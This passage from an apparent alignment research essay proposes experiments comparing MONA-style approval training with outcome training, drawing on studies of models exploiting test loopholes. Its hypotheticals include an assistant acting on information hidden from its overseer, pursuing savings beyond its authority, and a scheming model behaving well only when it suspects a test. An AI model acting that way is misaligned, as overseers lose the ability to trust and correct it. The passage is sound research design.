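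Neither study compares approval-trained with outcome-trained models outside their training conditions. Golechha and colleagues trained all their models on test results, with the loopholes open or closed. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, but only on the three tasks they used for training.

For a direct comparison, researchers could train groups of copies of one model in different ways. The first group would be trained on a flawed measure of results, and the second with MONA under an overseer who doesn't know about the flaws. The third would use the same overseer's ratings, but earlier steps would also get credit for the ratings of later ones. A fourth group, trained on results with the flaws removed, would show how much of any change comes from reinforcement learning in general. Each group would need several random seeds, and all the groups would need similar skill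 at honest work, since an unskilled system can't pursue consequences well even if it has learned to try.

The tests should then use unfamiliar tasks in which approval and consequences conflict. For example, the canteen assistant might learn from a supplier's email, which it can't show the overseer, that the overseer's favourite caterer is about to close. If it pursues only approval, it will still recommend that caterer, whereas if it pursues good lunches, it will recommend another despite the lower rating. Researchers could also test consequences that the assistant shouldn't pursue on its own authority, such as the savings from the long contracts.

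They could estimate how much weight the assistant gives to savings by varying the amount at stake. If it gives up 0.1 of predicted rating only when the extra savings exceed $200,000, its weight w in the earlier formula is 0.1 / 2 = 0.05. They should also measure this before training, because the original model may already give weight to some consequences.

Karnofsky's reply implies that the MONA group would show weaker preferences for unintended outcomes than the group trained on the flawed measure, while Byrnes's argument implies that it would still show some preference for consequences. The experiment should also vary how much thinking the system can do before each proposal, from a sentence to many pages, because Byrnes expects long thinking to make a system better at planning for what it wants.

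Such an experiment could miss a scheming model, which would have a reason to choose the approved option whenever it suspected a test. A reassuring result would also be weak evidence about the far more capable systems that Byrnes has in mind. But if the MONA models chose consequences over approval even in simple tasks, that would be the first experimental support for his conjecture, and researchers could study how the preference arose while the models were still too weak to do much harm.
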